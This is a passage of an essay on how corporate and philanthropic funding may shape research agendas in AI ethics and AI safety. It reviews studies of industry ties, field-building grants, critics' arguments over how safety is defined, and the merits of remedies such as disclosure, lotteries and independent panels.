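*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. By 1986, the tobacco industry's research council claimed to have spent over $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this work was good science, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking on health, such as the basic biology of cancer. The council's leaders rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The council could mislead the public with true findings because it controlled which questions were studied, so it is a closer parallel to funding in philosophy than a rigged drug trial is.

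Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if she had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Group | Had direct company funding | Had none | Unknown | Share of those known |
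|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

If company jobs, internships and support during graduate school also count, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories had some financial tie. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 articles on the social impact of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie.

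These figures show that company money is common, but they don't show that it changed anyone's work. Professors who wrote on ethics were no more likely to have received it than other professors who worked on AI, so the companies don't seem to have singled them out. A professor counts as funded even if the award came years before or after her paper on ethics. The "unknown" column is the largest for the whole sample, and people who publish their funding may differ from those who don't.

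The study's subjects were also computer scientists, who need computing power and often train students for jobs in industry. Philosophers need less from companies, so they may find it easier to work without them.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that companies intend to influence academics. They think repeated friendly contact is enough to influence them, because researchers come to share the companies' view that social problems have technical solutions. This is plausible, but their data don't test it. A before-and-after comparison like the one suggested for Templeton's grantees would test it.

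For evidence on selection, they cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Donors need advice from someone, so this is a problem only if the advisers prefer philosophers who won't annoy the donor, which is hard for an outsider to find out.

The companies also have a fair reply, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede part of it. Researchers often can't study a commercial AI system unless the company gives them access. A philosopher who refuses all contact with Google will be independent, but she may have to rely on news reports when she criticises its products.

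### How philanthropy built a community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al.) describes how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk became a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It analyses four activities that sustain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

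One account begins with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members have posted. Nobody pressures her, but if the group at her university had been about workers' rights, she might have had a different career.

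Philanthropists have deliberately funded much of the AI safety field's growth. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, describes the team's job as, roughly, getting more talented people to work on preventing global catastrophes. One of its grants, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024), gave $1.8 million over two years for events, outreach and other field-building programmes. Ahmed and colleagues write that the FTX Future Fund also strengthened the community in 2022, and that the community kept growing after the fund collapsed.

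Ahmed and colleagues offer the best evidence that funding changes which questions are studied through training, though they describe one community without comparing it to others. They show how money supported the forums and fellowships, but not how many of the same people would have found one another anyway.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 essay, catalogues 323 events in the field's history since 2005, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations. Field-building received $326 million of the $764 million in individual grants, more than any other category, although that includes large government programmes.

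Work on foundations and strategy, which includes most of the philosophy, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. The early period had only nine events, so the number probably went from about six in nine years to about five in two and a half. If so, philosophy lost most of its share of the field while its yearly output grew. The power camp in the invented example loses its share in much the same way. The author warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

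The essay also contains evidence that research doesn't always follow funding. Publications on mechanistic interpretability and related methods rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the essay identifies only about $1 million in grants for the subject. Some of the work came from AI companies such as Anthropic, which pay researchers salaries rather than grants. In AI governance, by contrast, annual grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, before publications increased. Funders may therefore have created the field of AI governance but had little to do with the growth of interpretability.

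Safety funders can reply that they rescued questions universities had neglected. The essay reports almost no money for AI safety before 2014, and until 2020 nearly all of it came from philanthropy. The two-camp calculation applies whether funding rescues neglected questions or distorts the field. A camp that starts with 10 per cent of the field and has the same 1.5 advantage reaches 27 per cent after three rounds. Whether that share is too large depends on how important the camp's questions are, and the two camps disagree about that.

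Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which avoided academia's baggage but may also have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is that graduate students have to defend their theses to people with no prior interest in the subject, who may be slow and uninformed but are unlikely to depend on the same donor as the student.

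### Critics and definitions

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that research on existential risk needs better methods and room for more than one set of values. In their 2024 revision, they say that one "techno-utopian" approach dominates the field. This approach defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a very large amount of future value, and it relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. They add that it suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

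Someone who accepts the techno-utopian definition of existential risk might count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived comfortably for a million years but never settled space. They would fund different research from someone who thinks existential risk is about people dying.

When the paper came out, Cremer said that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She didn't know whether the fear was justified, but it could affect research even if it wasn't. A researcher who thinks a paper could offend a major funder, and so hurt her chances of future grants, may drop the question even if she needs no funding to write the paper. The effect is strongest in fields with few funders, and there is no record of the papers that were dropped.

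There is also evidence against the complaint that funders discourage criticism. Cremer and Kemp published their paper, one prominent longtermist publicly offered to help fund criticism of longtermism, and Open Philanthropy kept funding the Global Priorities Institute while David Thorstad was publishing his criticisms there. But these examples all involve criticism that somebody wrote. Anonymous surveys asking researchers which papers they decided not to write, and why, would be better evidence than either the complaints or these examples.

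Funders can also shape research by defining a field. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the technical agenda then prevailing in AI safety couldn't answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office, and the article came as the British government was putting £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models.

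If a government defines safety as preventing a model from helping to build a weapon, a philosopher who studies how a welfare office uses the model is ineligible for its safety funding. She may reword her application or try to persuade people to change the definition. Lazar and Nelson tried to change it, with some success. CIFAR's 2026 awards were explicitly for "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety", though they totaled a small fraction of what the Alignment Project awarded.

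*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) defends an even wider definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, such as research on biased lending. Kirk-Giannini had trained as a fellow at the Center for AI Safety before arguing that the field's usual boundaries are too narrow. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that trainees will share the interests of the organisation that trained them.

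A definition this wide can't help a funder choose between grants, but a funder can keep narrow priorities without claiming that everything else falls outside safety.

### What each remedy would block

The table gives a rough judgment of how much five common proposals would do about each route.

| Remedy | Switching | Rewording | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little | Exposes it, if applications are public | Exposes it | Exposes it |
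| Mixed funding | Some | May increase it | Some, if the funders differ | Some, if the funders differ |
| General support | A lot, until renewal | A lot, until renewal | May make it worse | Little |
| Lotteries | A lot, if any topic is eligible | A lot, if any topic is eligible | A lot | Some |
| Arm's-length panels | Some | Some | Blocks the donor's choice, but not the panel's | Little |

Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online, and they disclose their own funding. One of them reports a past internship at Google and support from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. Readers can't easily decide how much to discount the paper's argument because of these ties, especially since its conclusion is hostile to Google. Drug companies' trials usually declare their funding too. The Cochrane reviewers still found a difference between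 those trials and others, but they could measure it only because the funding was declared.

For philosophy, it would help more if funders published grant applications, including rejected ones when the applicants agree. Readers could then compare what a philosopher proposed with what she wrote, which is the only good way to tell whether she had reworded her project to suit the funder.

Mixed funding may have protected the MINT Lab, and *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives some indirect support for this. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and about 80 per cent of those funded by industry and others. But companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising drugs alone, so the other funders may not have caused the difference.

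A second funder widens the range of questions studied only if its priorities differ from the first's. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, governments have put large sums into the field since 2023, mostly for field-building, evaluations and robustness (making systems reliable under unusual conditions). These new funders may not be interested in philosophical work on political authority. An applicant who needs money from both a religious foundation and a safety funder also has to reword the proposal for each.

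General support largely removes researchers' reason to switch questions or reword them during the grant. The HHMI study is the best evidence for this, though critics have raised reservations about it. Funders still choose whom to support, and because they can't choose the question, they have more reason to pick researchers whose views they already know.

In a lottery, the funder draws winners at random from the applications that meet a basic standard, so it can't favour one camp among them. If any topic is eligible, applicants also gain nothing by changing their topic or rewording their proposal. However, an outstanding proposal has no better chance than an adequate one. This matters less where assessors disagree about which proposals are outstanding, as philosophers generally do.

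A lottery also preserves any imbalance among its applicants. If 77 per cent of them belong to the character camp, about 77 per cent of winners will too. To correct an earlier imbalance, a funder would have to reserve some places for the smaller camp. It would then be choosing between camps again, though it could do so openly.

With an arm's-length panel, the donor gives the money and independent experts decide who gets it. Abdalla and Abdalla raise a similar idea when they ask whether companies should give only to national funding bodies or departments, not to individual researchers. Google could then no longer choose which philosophers to fund, but the experts might not be neutral. If funders have already raised the favoured camp to 77 per cent of a field, a panel of ten drawn at random from the field will have about eight members from that camp. The panel might also judge applicants by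 their publications, and the favoured camp has had more time to publish. These problems are a good reason to share Holman and Bruner's doubts about independent funding as a cure for industry bias.

None of the five does much to stop a well-funded camp from training more students. A funder could give doctoral scholarships directly to students, who could then choose any supervisor and change subject without losing the money. For example, a student who started out working on chatbots and kindness could switch to studying who owns the chatbots if she found she cared more about that. But students tend to choose well-known supervisors, many of whom became well known with a funder's help.
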